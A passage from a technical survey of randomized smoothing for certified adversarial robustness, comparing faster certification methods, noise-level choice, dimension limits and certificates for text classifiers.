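Václav Voráček brought confidence sequences to smoothing in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024). An earlier approach, *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Chen and colleagues, 2022), chooses a sample size for each input. The user sets the largest acceptable loss of radius, and the program looks for the smallest sample that stays within it. Lin and colleagues timed both methods on an A100, using networks trained with noise at σ = 0.5:

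| Method | CIFAR-10, time | CIFAR-10, certified at 0.5 | ImageNet, time | ImageNet, certified at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 100,000 copies | 9.8 s | 41.4% | 123.5 s | 45.4% |
| Sample size chosen per input | 6.6 s | 39.3% | 109.9 s | 41.0% |
| Confidence sequence | 1.2 s | 40.9% | 24.9 s | 45.6% |

The confidence sequence is five to eight times faster than standard sampling, has almost the same certified accuracy, and keeps the pointwise guarantee. Its main drawback is that it tests only one radius, which the user must choose before sampling begins. A "yes" at radius 0.5 doesn't show whether the prediction would also hold at 0.8.

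### Reusing the votes of an earlier model

Developers often modify a classifier after certifying it, for example by storing its weights with fewer digits to make it run faster. The old certificates don't cover the new model, but the old votes are still useful if the two models nearly always agree. Shubham Ugare and colleagues introduced the idea of reusing these votes in *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification* (2023).

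The new model can lose votes for the candidate class only on noisy copies where it disagrees with the old model. Its probability for that class is therefore at least the old model's probability minus the disagreement rate. That rate is close to zero, so estimating it takes far fewer samples than estimating a rate of, say, 90%.

Suppose the old model gave 90,000 of 100,000 votes to the candidate class, and the two models agree on all of 1,000 noisy copies. If each of the two estimates has a failure probability of 0.0005, for a total of at most 0.001, then the old top-class probability is at least 0.897 and the disagreement rate is at most 0.0076. The new top-class probability is therefore at least 0.889. With σ = 0.5, the certified radius falls from 0.63 to 0.61. Certifying the new model from scratch would take about 8,000 calls instead of 1,000 to get the same bound.

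This guarantee is also pointwise. The argument uses only the labels, so it should also apply to a vision-language model whose answers have been sorted into classes. But the method saves model calls only on inputs the developer has already certified, so it suits a fixed test set and doesn't help with new queries. A large update, such as retraining, may also produce so much disagreement that little certified radius remains.

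### Replacing the samples with a calculation

Other methods avoid most of the calls by predicting the vote. *Accelerated Smoothing* (Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2024) trains a second network to predict how many votes each class would get. In the comparison by Lin and colleagues, the method took 6.2 seconds per ImageNet image instead of 123.5, after 180 to 190 hours of preparing training data. But the second network's predictions can be wrong by an unknown amount, so the method gives no formal guarantee.

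Laplace-bridged smoothing, the method of Lin and colleagues, replaces the noisy runs with a formula. It works in four steps:

1. Run the network once on the clean input, and calculate how its internal features would change with each input value if the network were linear.
2. Use this linear model to convert the Gaussian noise on the input into a Gaussian distribution of class scores. Add an allowance for uncertainty in the last layer's weights.
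3. Replace that distribution with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities that sum to 1.
4. Draw 100,000 samples from the Dirichlet distribution, count how often the candidate class comes first, and put the count into the usual confidence bound and radius formula.

The draws in step 4 take little time because they don't involve the network. A certificate took 0.7 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 10.8 seconds on ImageNet. On the Raspberry Pi, it took 1.4 seconds instead of 691, a 494-fold speed-up.

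The certified radius leaves out the error of the approximation, although Lin and colleagues state that the method preserves the formal guarantee. Their theorem covers only step 3. Treating the network as linear is accurate only for small noise, and nothing bounds the resulting error. At σ = 0.5, the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ₂ length of about 28, while the certified radii are around 1 or less. A neural network is unlikely to be close to linear over a distance of 28.

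On CIFAR-10, as on ImageNet, the formula gives much better results than real sampling. For networks trained without noise, accuracy at radius 0 is 85.4% with the formula and 8.4% with sampling, so the formula apparently misses most of the damage from noise. Testing a few hundred real noisy copies per image would reveal the problem, so that check is worth running before using the formula to save time.

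### Proxy certificates

A test that needs few model calls but is sometimes wrong can still be useful if its error rate is known. Zargarbashi and colleagues built their proxy certificates on this idea. Their test runs the base classifier on a single noisy copy of the input and approves the prediction if the classifier's confidence in it exceeds a threshold. A calibration step sets the threshold so that false approvals, in which the test approves a prediction that an attacker has changed, stay below a chosen tolerance (5% in most of their experiments).

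Calibration needs a few hundred clean inputs that resemble those the system will receive. They don't need labels. For each one, the developer does the following:

1. Take a vote over 50 noisy copies to get the predicted class, and use another 1,950 copies to test whether the prediction has a certificate at the required radius r.
2. Make one more noisy copy and record the base classifier's confidence in the predicted class.

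No attack within radius r can change the prediction for a certified input, so approving that input is safe. Only approvals of uncertified inputs count as possible errors. The developer chooses the lowest threshold at which these approvals are rare enough.

The rate of mistaken approvals on clean inputs has to be below 5%, because an attacker can also alter the input to make approval more likely. The proxy's yes-or-no answer is itself a classifier under Gaussian noise, so the smoothing theorem limits how much an attacker can raise its approval rate. At σ = 0.5 and r = 0.14, an average rate of 2.7% on clean inputs can rise to at most 5% under attack. With 500 calibration inputs and a small correction for sample size, the threshold may let through at most 12 uncertified ones. At r = 0.5, the clean rate has to be below 0.41%, so the threshold may let through only one.

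For each query, the system makes 50 model calls to choose the class and one to decide whether to approve it. Calibrating on 500 inputs takes about a million calls, and the system saves that many after roughly 500 queries.

A second version of the method uses the proxy as a first filter. When the proxy rejects an input, the system falls back on the full sampling procedure. Zargarbashi and colleagues tested both versions on ImageNet with a noise-trained ResNet-50 at σ = 0.5, against a standard certificate that takes 2,000 calls:

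| Radius | Certified by sampling | Approved by proxy | Certified accuracy, sampling | Certified accuracy, proxy | Calls with fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.8% | 72.9% | 60.0% | 56.8% | 523 |
| 0.14 | 70.1% | 56.1% | 56.1% | 48.5% | 829 |
| 0.25 | 64.9% | 46.3% | 53.6% | 41.7% | 1,042 |
| 0.5 | 54.7% | 29.0% | 47.6% | 28.0% | 1,512 |

Using the proxy alone cuts the model calls from 2,000 to 51 at every radius. At radius 0.14, it approves 56% of the inputs, compared with the 70% that sampling certifies. It approves fewer inputs as the radius grows, and none at 0.75.

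With the fallback, the system needs 829 calls on average at radius 0.14 and certifies 72.4% of the inputs. Sampling alone certifies 70.1%, and the extra 2.3 points are all inputs that the proxy approved but sampling would not have certified. The average of 829 is based on the proxy rejecting 39.9% of the inputs. If it rejects 43.9%, as the 56.1% in the table implies, the average is about 907.

More work during calibration can raise the approval rate. In a variant called ProxC-H, the developer runs 20,000 noisy copies of each calibration input. The developer then calculates how far an attack could raise that input's own chance of approval, instead of applying the theorem to the average. With a diffusion denoiser and a BEiT-large classifier at radius 0.5, this raised the share approved from 37.5% to 49.8%, while sampling approved 68.4%. ProxC-H also worked at radius 0.75, approving 38.9%.

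ProxC-A, the variant with the fewest model calls, uses only one because it takes both the class and the confidence from the same noisy copy. Its calibration compares the class on the clean input with the class on a noisy copy, so it needs no certificates. However, the prediction becomes random and may change when the user submits the same input again.

### When the attacker chooses the input

Unlike the standard certificate, the proxy has only a marginal guarantee, meaning that on average it will falsely approve no more than 5% of future inputs. This 5% is a share of all inputs, so if the proxy approves 56% of them, the guarantee allows almost 9% of the approvals to be wrong.

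The proxy's average error rate can hide large differences between classes and confidence levels. Zargarbashi and colleagues found that 6% of the CIFAR-10 images the proxy approved at radius 0.12 had no certificate, but the share was 12% among approvals for cats and deer. On ImageNet at the same radius, the proxy wrongly approved 4.3% of all inputs in the 100 worst classes and none in the 100 best. Errors are also much more common just above the confidence threshold. On CIFAR-10, they affected 10 to 11% of images with a confidence between 0.66 and 0.88, but only 0.1% of the tenth with the highest confidence.

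The guarantee holds even if an attacker alters each input by up to r, but it assumes that the attacker doesn't choose the clean inputs. This is reasonable for a camera on a factory line, where someone might tamper with the images but can't decide which items pass the camera. It is much less reasonable for a public upload form, where an attacker who knows the model can search offline for images that the proxy is likely to approve wrongly, then submit only those. The 5% limit then doesn't apply, because the inputs no longer resemble the calibration set.

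Repeated attempts cause a similar problem, because the proxy draws new noise for every query and the guarantee covers one query at a time. If an altered image has a 5% chance of approval, an attacker who submits it 20 times has a 64% chance of getting it approved at least once. A service could limit this by storing its decision on each image, but the attacker could then submit slightly different versions.

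Even without an attacker, the error rate depends on which inputs the developer used for calibration. At radius 0.12 on CIFAR-10, where the limit for clean images is 2.97%, calibration sets of 100 images gave an average error rate of 2.9% with a standard deviation of 1.7 points, which put many individual sets above the limit. The standard deviation fell to 0.8 points with 500 images and 0.3 with 5,000. If the inputs change over time, the developer has to calibrate again.

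Zargarbashi and colleagues attacked the proxy on CIFAR-10, using a method designed to break smoothed classifiers. The rate of false approvals stayed below 2% at every radius. But they attacked ordinary test images, so the experiment supports the average guarantee but doesn't test what happens when an attacker selects the images.

They recommend the proxy for tasks that can tolerate a known error rate, such as auditing a large dataset or monitoring robustness. They also suggest using it to decide which inputs need the full certificate. That second use is a security weakness because the system runs the full certificate only on inputs the proxy rejects, so it never catches a false approval. Where attackers can choose their own inputs, early stopping with a confidence sequence is a safer way to reduce model calls.

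## Setting the noise level and judging the size of the radius

The main setting in randomized smoothing is the noise level σ. The certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(p_A), where p_A is the top class's share of the vote, so doubling σ would double the radius if p_A stayed the same. In practice p_A falls, because heavier noise hides more of the image from the base classifier.

### Picking σ for a target radius

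A prediction is certified at radius r if its top-class probability is above Φ(r/σ). Raising σ lowers this threshold, but it also lowers the top-class probability. The table shows the certified accuracy in the ImageNet experiment of Carlini and colleagues, with the threshold for each cell in brackets.

| Target radius | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71.1% (97.7%) | 67.8% (84.1%) | 50.0% (69.1%) |
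| 1.0 | 0% (99.997%) | 54.3% (97.7%) | 42.0% (84.1%) |
| 1.5 | 0% | 38.1% (99.9%) | 35.5% (93.3%) |
| 2.0 | 0% | 0% (99.997%) | 29.5% (97.7%) |

At radius 0.5, the lowest noise level does best even though its threshold is the strictest. The zeros occur where the radius exceeds the sampling limit of about 3.2σ.

A vote share of 97.7% certifies a radius of 2σ at any noise level, so the cells for that radius show how noise affects the vote. Of the images that the smoothed classifier gets right, 86% reach that share at σ = 0.25, 70% at σ = 0.5, and 49% at σ = 1.0. Heavier noise causes more wrong answers and also makes the vote less one-sided on images still classified correctly, so radii grow more slowly than σ.

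In every row, the best of the three noise levels is between a third and a half of the target radius, so half the target is a sensible first guess. But three levels are few, and at radius 1.5 a value such as σ = 0.75 might do better than the tested levels on either side of it. With a diffusion denoiser, the developer can try values in between without training anything. The images used for this search should be separate from the final test set.

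Developers should base the target radius on the attacks they expect. A system that rejects inputs with a certified radius below 0.5 needs about twice that radius on clean images, so its developer should read the row for 1.0 and choose σ = 0.5. If attacks are rare, accuracy on ordinary images may matter more. That accuracy falls by 5.7 points from σ = 0.25 to σ = 0.5, and by another 17.1 points at σ = 1.0.

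### Noise costs some classes more than others

These averages don't show which classes lose accuracy. Jeet Mohapatra and colleagues proved in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2021) that smoothing can shrink the region of input space that belongs to a class, and that this harms some classes more than others.

Smoothing leaves a flat decision boundary in place. If the boundary curves around a class, more than half of the noisy copies of a point on the boundary fall outside the class's region, so the boundary moves inward and the surrounding class's region grows.

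In an extreme case, the class disappears from the smoothed classifier's output. In the one-dimensional example of Cohen and colleagues, the base classifier returns B only between −0.613 and 0.613. With σ = 1, B gets only 46% of the vote even at the centre of this interval, so the smoothed classifier never returns B. With σ = 0.5, B gets 78% of the vote at the centre, so the smoothed classifier returns B there.

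Having several neighbouring classes has a similar effect. Suppose two flat boundaries at right angles enclose a class. A noisy copy stays in the class only if it is on the correct side of both, so a point equally far from the two must be at least 0.54σ from each for the class to keep its majority. With ten such boundaries, the distance rises to 1.5σ. A dog breed that resembles many other breeds probably loses more than a class with few lookalikes.

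Mohapatra and colleagues also found that training the base classifier on noisy images does not necessarily fix the problem. A developer should therefore compare per-class accuracy at each candidate σ. The overall accuracy of Carlini and colleagues' classifier falls from 88.6% without smoothing to 60.0% at σ = 1.0, and that drop could reflect a moderate loss in every class or a near-total loss in a few hundred classes.

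### What a radius means in pixels

An ℓ₂ radius of 1.0 allows one pixel value to change by 255 brightness steps, but if the change is spread over a whole photograph, each value can change only slightly. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the square root of the number of values is 388. A perturbation of ℓ₂ size 0.5 that changes every value equally therefore changes each by 0.5/388, or about a third of one brightness step. An ordinary image file stores only whole steps, so an attacker could instead alter about 16,000 of the values by one step each.

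Many studies of ℓ∞ attacks on ImageNet let the attacker change every value by up to four steps, written 4/255. Changing every value by the full four steps gives a perturbation with an ℓ₂ size of 6.1, which is 12 times a radius of 0.5. Certifying a radius of 6.1 with a vote share of 97.7% would require a noise level of about 3, and the classifier of Carlini and colleagues already fails on 40% of images at σ = 1.0.

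Many visible changes have a still larger ℓ₂ size. A white sticker of 10 by 10 pixels on a black background has a size of 17.3. Even brightening a whole photograph by 1% of the full range, which few people would notice, has a size of 3.9.

Radii from different datasets are not directly comparable. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so within a radius of 0.5 every value can change by 2.3 steps, seven times as much as on the larger image. The pixel scale also matters, because a radius on a scale from −1 to 1 equals half that radius on the usual scale.

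### Why better noise cannot remove the dimension factor

Dividing an ℓ₂ radius by √d, where d is the number of input values, gives an ℓ∞ radius, which is very small for a large image. Several groups have proved limits on how much any other kind of noise can help.

Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, studied noise that is independent for each input value and has the same symmetric distribution everywhere. They assume that the certificate uses only the vote shares of the top two classes. The largest radius it can certify in ℓ∞ size then shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. The ℓ∞ case follows from a short argument:

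1. The attacker adds the same small amount t to every input value, which raises the sum of the values by td.
2. The noise changes the sum as well, but its positive and negative parts largely cancel. The standard deviation of the noise in the sum is only σ√d.
3. Imagine a base classifier that looks only at the sum and returns A below some cut-off. The cut-off is at the point where A gets a share p_A of the vote. The vote shares cannot rule this classifier out, so a valid certificate has to allow for it.
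4. Chebyshev's inequality limits how often a random quantity falls far from its average. For symmetric noise, it implies that the cut-off is at most σ√d / √(2(1 − p_A)) above the average.
5. A loses its majority once the attack has raised the sum by that much. No certificate can therefore cover a change of t = σ / √(2(1 − p_A)d) to every value.

For a 224 by 224 image with σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, this limit is 2.3 brightness steps. Gaussian noise certifies 0.76 steps, so replacing it could improve the radius by a factor of three at most. The same attack has an ℓ₂ size of t√d, in which the dimension cancels, so the argument does not shrink the ℓ₂ radius.

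*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) drops the assumption of independence. It proves that any noise distribution that certifies a fixed ℓ∞ radius for every base classifier must have a variance that grows in proportion to d in at least 99% of the input coordinates, so the noise level must grow with √d. The paper concludes that certifying with Gaussian noise and dividing the ℓ₂ radius by √d is close to the best that smoothing can do.

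That describes the rate of growth, but the actual amounts are less clear-cut. Suppose a certificate should cover 4/255 on a 224 by 224 image when A gets 75% of the vote and B gets 25%. Gaussian noise would need σ = 9, and by the Chebyshev argument, any independent symmetric noise needs at least 4.3. But the explicit bound of Blum and colleagues requires only about 0.3, and denoised smoothing works well at that level. Their theorem alone therefore does not rule out a useful certificate at this image size, although nobody has found noise that would provide one.

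Yang and colleagues proved a limit that holds even if the noise changes from one input to the next. They assume that, for any two inputs at distance 1 or more, some base classifier gives clearly different vote shares after smoothing. A certificate that uses only the top-class probability can then guarantee an ℓ∞ radius at most of order 1/√d. For ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ changes, the limit is a constant that does not depend on image size.

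*Completing the Picture* (Wu, Bojchevski and colleagues, 2021) derives an upper bound on the ℓ₂ radius for any continuous noise that is symmetric about zero. In slightly simplified form, the radius is less than 5/√d times the distance from zero that contains a share p_A of the noise. This is consistent with the constant ℓ₂ radius of Gaussian smoothing, because the length of Gaussian noise is itself close to σ√d in high dimensions. The two factors of √d cancel and leave a bound of about 5σ for an image of any size. The radius shrinks with dimension only if σ does, and Wu and colleagues plot their bound for σ = 1/√d.

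### Whether larger images tolerate more noise

Cohen and colleagues argued in 2019 that higher resolution makes up for the dimension factor. Suppose a better camera records four pixels where the old one recorded one. A classifier can average each group of four, which halves the noise, so it can handle σ = 1.0 as well as it handled σ = 0.5 at the old resolution. The certified ℓ₂ radius doubles, but so does √d, so the ℓ∞ radius stays the same.

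This is compatible with the theorems. Blum and colleagues show that σ must grow with √d, and averaging can compensate for exactly that growth. The condition set by Yang and colleagues is also stricter than it first appears. Two images are at ℓ∞ distance 1 if a single value differs by the full range, so smoothing must preserve even that difference, which would be almost undetectable at σ = 9. A classifier might still tell a photograph of a cat from one of a dog, because they differ in many thousands of values.

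The reply holds only if the extra pixels repeat existing information. Classes that depend on fine texture gain less from averaging. Enlarging an existing image does not help, because replacing each pixel with four copies also doubles the ℓ₂ size of any perturbation.

Carlini and colleagues' results allow a rough test of this argument. An ImageNet picture has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 picture, so it should tolerate seven times the noise. At σ = 0.5, their CIFAR-10 classifier keeps 79% of its ordinary accuracy. Interpolating between their ImageNet results gives the same share at about σ = 0.7, which is 1.4 times the noise. ImageNet is at a disadvantage in this comparison because it has 1,000 classes instead of ten, but the gap between 1.4 and 7 is wide. Higher resolution helps on these datasets but falls well short of cancelling the dimension factor.

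### Learning more about the base classifier

The limits apply to certificates that use only the vote at one noise level. A second measurement can rule out some of the worst-case classifiers that keep the radius small.

The one-dimensional classifier that returns B between −0.613 and 0.613 shows how. At x = 0 and σ = 1, its certified radius is only 0.1, because a flat boundary 0.1 away would give A the same 54% of the vote. At σ = 2, A's share would fall to 52% with that flat boundary, but it rises to 76%. This rules out the flat boundary, so the true radius must be larger than 0.1.

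In *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing*, Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues (2022) looked for this pattern in CIFAR-10 networks, using noise spread evenly over a ball. For nearly half of the correctly classified images, the vote for the correct class rose when they made the ball slightly larger. The usual certificate underestimates the robustness of all those predictions. They also proved that, in high dimensions, the certificate can miss almost all of the robustness if the decision boundary is sharply curved.

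Ettedgui and colleagues propose keeping the original noise for the vote and using other noise distributions only to examine the base classifier, so accuracy does not change. With enough distributions, the certificate comes as close as desired to the smoothed classifier's true robustness. The proof covers the input space with a fine grid and measures the classifier in every cell, but the number of cells grows exponentially with dimension. For CIFAR-10 images, splitting the range of each input value in two would already produce a 925-digit number of cells. They also show that knowing the shape of the decision boundary in advance can drastically reduce the work, but nobody has that knowledge for an ordinary network.

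Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, use only one extra noise distribution. They measure the vote under the original noise and again under a truncated version containing only the shorter noise vectors. The worst-case classifier must then match both vote shares. If the network is nearly always right under the truncated noise, its mistakes must lie far from the input, where a small perturbation has less effect on the vote.

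Under an ideal version of that condition, the certified ℓ₂ radius is at least 0.02σ√d for sufficiently large d. This lower bound grows with image size, from 1.1σ for a CIFAR-10 image to 7.8σ for a 224 by 224 image, while ordinary smoothing certifies 2.3σ at p_A = 0.99. The theorem requires the base classifier to make no mistakes within a ball that holds a fixed share of the noise, which no finite sample can confirm. It also replaces the Gaussian with a related distribution whose vectors vary more in length.

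The practical version computes a radius from the two measured vote shares and accounts for sampling error, so it does not rely on the ideal condition. With 100,000 noisy copies, Li and colleagues certified consistently larger radii than standard methods on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The radii kept growing as they raised the number of copies from 200,000 to 800,000, so getting the full benefit takes a lot of computation. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023), a review of the field, lists double sampling as the only proposed solution to the dimension problem that came with proofs.

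### Splitting the image into smaller ones

Another approach is to smooth in fewer dimensions. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) divides each image into two smaller ones by taking different pixels from every two-by-two block. Neighbouring pixels are usually alike, so each half still shows the whole scene. A base classifier labels noisy copies of each half, and the class with the highest combined vote share is the prediction.

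Let p₁ and p₂ be lower bounds on the winner's vote shares in the two halves. The certified radius is

R = (σ/√2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) + Φ⁻¹(p₂))

To change the result, the attacker has to perturb the two halves by amounts that add up to at least σ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) + Φ⁻¹(p₂)). The total ℓ₂ size is the square root of the sum of their squares. For a given sum, this is smallest when the two amounts are equal, which gives the factor of 1/√2.

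With σ = 0.5 and 90% of the vote in both halves, the radius is 0.91. Ordinary smoothing certifies a radius of 0.64 with the same vote share. But half an image is harder to classify, so if the whole image gets 90%, each half must get at least 82% for the split to certify a larger radius.

For a linear classifier that relies equally on both halves, the gain and the loss cancel exactly, because ordinary smoothing already certifies the true radius of a linear classifier. Splitting therefore helps only if a network loses less from missing pixels than a linear classifier would. Xia and colleagues report substantial improvements in accuracy and certified radius on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The method needs classifiers that work on the reduced images. Even with perfect halves, the gain is at most a factor of 1.41, far less than the factor of 388 between ℓ₂ and ℓ∞.

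### Discarding noisy copies

A developer may also want to restrict the noise to plausible inputs by discarding noisy copies that violate some rule or that the base classifier classifies with low confidence. The remaining votes are often more one-sided, but Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) show in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* when this does not justify a larger radius.

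Suppose a filter discards nine of every ten noisy copies of an input, and the classifier labels 90% of the rest A. Then only 9% of all the noisy copies are both kept and labelled A. The smoothing theorem limits how fast that 9% can change as the input moves, but the 90% also depends on the share of copies the filter keeps, which can change too.

In an example with one input value and σ = 1, the filter keeps only noisy copies below −1 or above 1, where the classifier is confident. The classifier labels the lower group A and the upper group B. At x = −0.1, A gets 57.6% of the surviving votes. Putting that share into the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19, but the prediction changes at x = 0, only 0.1 away.

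The usual formula remains valid if the permitted inputs form a convex set, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. The set of images with all values between 0 and 1 is convex. For other sets, the program can include discarded copies in the total when it calculates the vote shares, which gives exactly 0.1 in the example. This makes the radius smaller, because A's share of all copies is lower than its share of the copies the program keeps.

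Khilji and colleagues derived a less cautious formula for filters that never spread the surviving copies too widely. On a newer set of test images for the CIFAR-10 classes, the formula, used with one such filter, certified more images than counting the discards did and took no extra model calls. They also examined a confidence filter released by other researchers and found predictions that changed inside the radius the usual formula gives.

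### A noise level for each input

The best σ differs from image to image. An easily recognised image can still get a correct vote under heavy noise, which allows a large radius, while a difficult one may get a correct vote only at σ = 0.25. One option is to certify every image at several noise levels and keep the largest radius.

This breaks the proof, which compares the votes at x and x + δ under the same noise. Suppose the program picks σ = 0.5 for an image, and A wins at that noise level with a radius of 0.64. An attacker changes the image by 0.01, and the program now finds a larger radius at σ = 0.25, where B wins. The original certificate at σ = 0.5 is still correct, but the program no longer uses that noise level.

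The repair is to prove that the choice of σ stays the same too. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, which shares its name with the image-splitting method but is unrelated to it, do this with a second smoothed classifier:

1. A small network, the estimator, looks at noisy copies of the input and votes for one of the permitted noise levels. CERTIFY gives this choice a radius, as it would for any other class.
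2. The main classifier votes on new noisy copies at the chosen level, and CERTIFY gives the prediction its own radius.
3. The final certified radius is the smaller of the two.

Within that radius, the program always picks the same σ, so the ordinary proof applies. Each step uses half of the failure probability α. Sun and colleagues also verified the proofs with Lean, a program that checks mathematics. Earlier methods either limited how quickly σ could vary or stored a region with a fixed σ around each earlier input, which made a result depend on previous queries.

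To train the estimator, they certified each training image at each noise level, using only 100 noisy copies. The estimator learned to favour the level that gave the largest radius, with a smaller penalty for a wrong choice if its radius was almost as large. They then fine-tuned the main classifier at the noise levels the estimator selected.

Their ImageNet results include the cascade of Jeong and Shin, which tries the highest noise level first, and the pipeline of Carlini and colleagues at two fixed noise levels:

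| Method | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.5, no fine-tuning | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| Fixed σ = 1.0, no fine-tuning | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Cascade, fine-tuned | 75.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
| Sun and colleagues, fine-tuned | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

The new method beats the cascade by 3 to 7 points at radii from 0.5 to 1.5 and loses by 8 points at radius 2.0. A classifier with a fixed σ of 0.5 does better than the new method at every radius up to 1.5, even without fine-tuning. It falls behind only at radius 2.0, where it scores zero because 10,000 noisy copies cannot certify a radius of 4σ. Sun and colleagues nevertheless present the new method's performance across small and large radii as unattainable with a single noise level.

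The results on CIFAR-10 are similar. At radius 0.5, the fine-tuned method certifies 45.3% of the images and the cascade 39.2%, but a fixed σ of 0.5 certifies 49.5% and a fixed σ of 0.25 certifies 57.0%. Part of the loss comes from the estimator, which can pick a poor noise level or have too small a radius of its own. It also increases the computing time per image by about 60%, from 14.1 to 22.6 seconds.

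The method helps more when the classifier varies along with the noise level. The theorem allows a separate classifier for each level, so the estimator can send easy images to a model trained for large radii and the rest to one trained for small radii. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, Sun and colleagues first used the same off-the-shelf model at σ = 0.25 and σ = 1.0. When they replaced it with a stronger model specialized for each level, the combined system improved without changes to the certification procedure. For a developer with one target radius and one classifier, a well-chosen fixed σ is simpler, needs less computation and, on these figures, is more accurate.

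## Certifying text classifiers, where Gaussian noise has no meaning

Gaussian smoothing adds a small random number to every input value. This has no meaning for text, because it is made of words and there are no intermediate values between "good" and "film". Certifying a text classifier therefore requires a different kind of noise and a different way to measure the size of a change.

Language models represent each word as an embedding, a list of numbers with 300 values in the common GloVe vectors and 768 in BERT, the language model behind many text classifiers. Adding Gaussian noise to the embeddings gives a valid ℓ₂ certificate, but an attacker can only type words, and almost no point in the certified ball corresponds to a text. The ball covers a word swap only if the two words' embeddings are close enough. Insertions are harder to cover because a new word shifts every later word by one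 position. If the embeddings of neighbouring words are typically a distance D apart, adding one word at the start of a 50-word text changes the input by about 7D.

A second difficulty is that changing one word can change a text's correct label. A photograph of a panda still shows a panda after any change of ℓ₂ size 0.5, but "The film is good" becomes a negative review when "good" is replaced with "bad". A classifier that returned the same class for every one-word variant of that sentence would be wrong about some of them. A text certificate must therefore either restrict which words the attacker may use or apply to labels that depend on more than a few words.

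### Three ways to count an attack

A threat model defines which changes the attacker may make. Most text certificates use one of three:

- **Synonym substitution.** The attacker may replace words, possibly all of them, but only with synonyms from a fixed table.
- **Substitution of a few words.** The attacker may replace up to r words with anything, including misspellings and nonsense. This is the ℓ₀ size, also called the Hamming distance.
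- **Edit distance.** The attacker may make up to r edits, each of which inserts, deletes or replaces one word. One word added at the start counts as one edit, whereas a position-by-position comparison would count nearly every word as changed.

The certificates for all three use the same overlap argument as uniform noise on images. If the original and altered texts share a fraction 1 − Δ of their noisy copies, no class's probability can change by more than Δ. The top class A therefore stays ahead of the runner-up B if p_A − p_B > 2Δ. When p_B is 1 − p_A, this becomes p_A > ½ + Δ. Only the formula for Δ depends on the kind of noise.

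### Random synonyms

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) uses random synonyms as the noise. It gives each word two sets. The synonym set contains the words whose GloVe vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to the original word's, and the attacker may substitute any of them. The larger perturbation set contains up to 100 of the closest words that a chain of synonyms connects to the original. Each noisy copy of the text replaces every word with a random member of its perturbation set.

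Let q be the share of a word's perturbation set that it has in common with the set of its least similar synonym. If the attacker may change R words, then

Δ = 1 − (the product of the R smallest values of q in the text)

When a chain contains no more than 100 words, all of them have the same perturbation set. Their q is 1, and swapping one for another has no effect on the vote, so the certificate can allow the attacker to replace every word at once. If ten words in a text have q = 0.95 and the rest have q = 1, Δ is 0.40 and the prediction is safe if p_A is above 0.90. With fourteen such words, Δ exceeds one half, and even a unanimous vote is not enough to certify the prediction. Ye and colleagues also proved that no better bound is possible from the vote shares alone.

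They tested the method on IMDB, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative, using 5,000 noisy copies per review and allowing the attacker to change every word. An ordinary BERT classifier got 91% of the reviews right, but only 20.1% under a known synonym attack. The smoothed BERT had a certified accuracy of 87.35%. Smoothing a small convolutional network gave 81.16%, slightly above the 79.74% from the best interval arithmetic method, which does not work on BERT. On Amazon product reviews with five possible ratings, certified accuracy was only 24.92% with smoothing and 14.00% with interval arithmetic.

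The size of the perturbation set plays the role of σ. With 20 words per set, the convolutional network's ordinary accuracy was 88.5% and its certified accuracy was 65.6%. With 1,000 words, the figures were 67.5% and 65.1%, so almost every correct prediction had a certificate but far fewer predictions were correct. Certified accuracy was highest with 100 words per set.

The guarantee covers only substitutions listed in the table, so it doesn't extend to misspellings or to synonyms the table omits. In *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023) object that a defender cannot realistically know how an attacker will choose synonyms.

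### Hiding most of the words

Their own method, RanMASK, needs no table. It replaces a random subset of the words with blanks before passing the text to the base classifier. The idea comes from randomized ablation, a method of hiding image pixels that Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi developed in 2020. *RobustMask* (2025), which applies masking to search rankings, explains that if an attacker changes only a few words, those words are unlikely to all be visible in the same masked copy.

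The certificate follows from counting. Suppose that a text has N words, each copy keeps k of them, and the attacker changes r. There are C(N, k) equally likely ways to choose the words to keep, where C(N, k) is the number of ways to pick k things from N. Of these, C(N − r, k) avoid every changed word. The two texts produce identical copies in those cases, so

Δ = 1 − C(N − r, k) / C(N, k)

For a 50-word text that keeps ten words, one changed word stays hidden in 40 of every 50 copies. Δ is then 0.20, and the certificate needs a p_A above 0.70. The chance that two changed words both stay hidden is 40/50 × 39/49, or 0.64, and each further word lowers it again:

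| Changed words | p_A needed, keeping 10 of 50 | p_A needed, keeping 5 of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.996 | 0.78 |
| 4 | impossible | 0.85 |
| 5 | impossible | 0.92 |
| 6 | impossible | 0.99 |
| 7 | impossible | impossible |

If masking keeps half of the words, it cannot certify a prediction against even one changed word. That word is visible in half of the masked copies, so Δ is 0.5 and p_A would have to be above 1, which is impossible. Certification therefore requires a classifier that works from a small fraction of the text.

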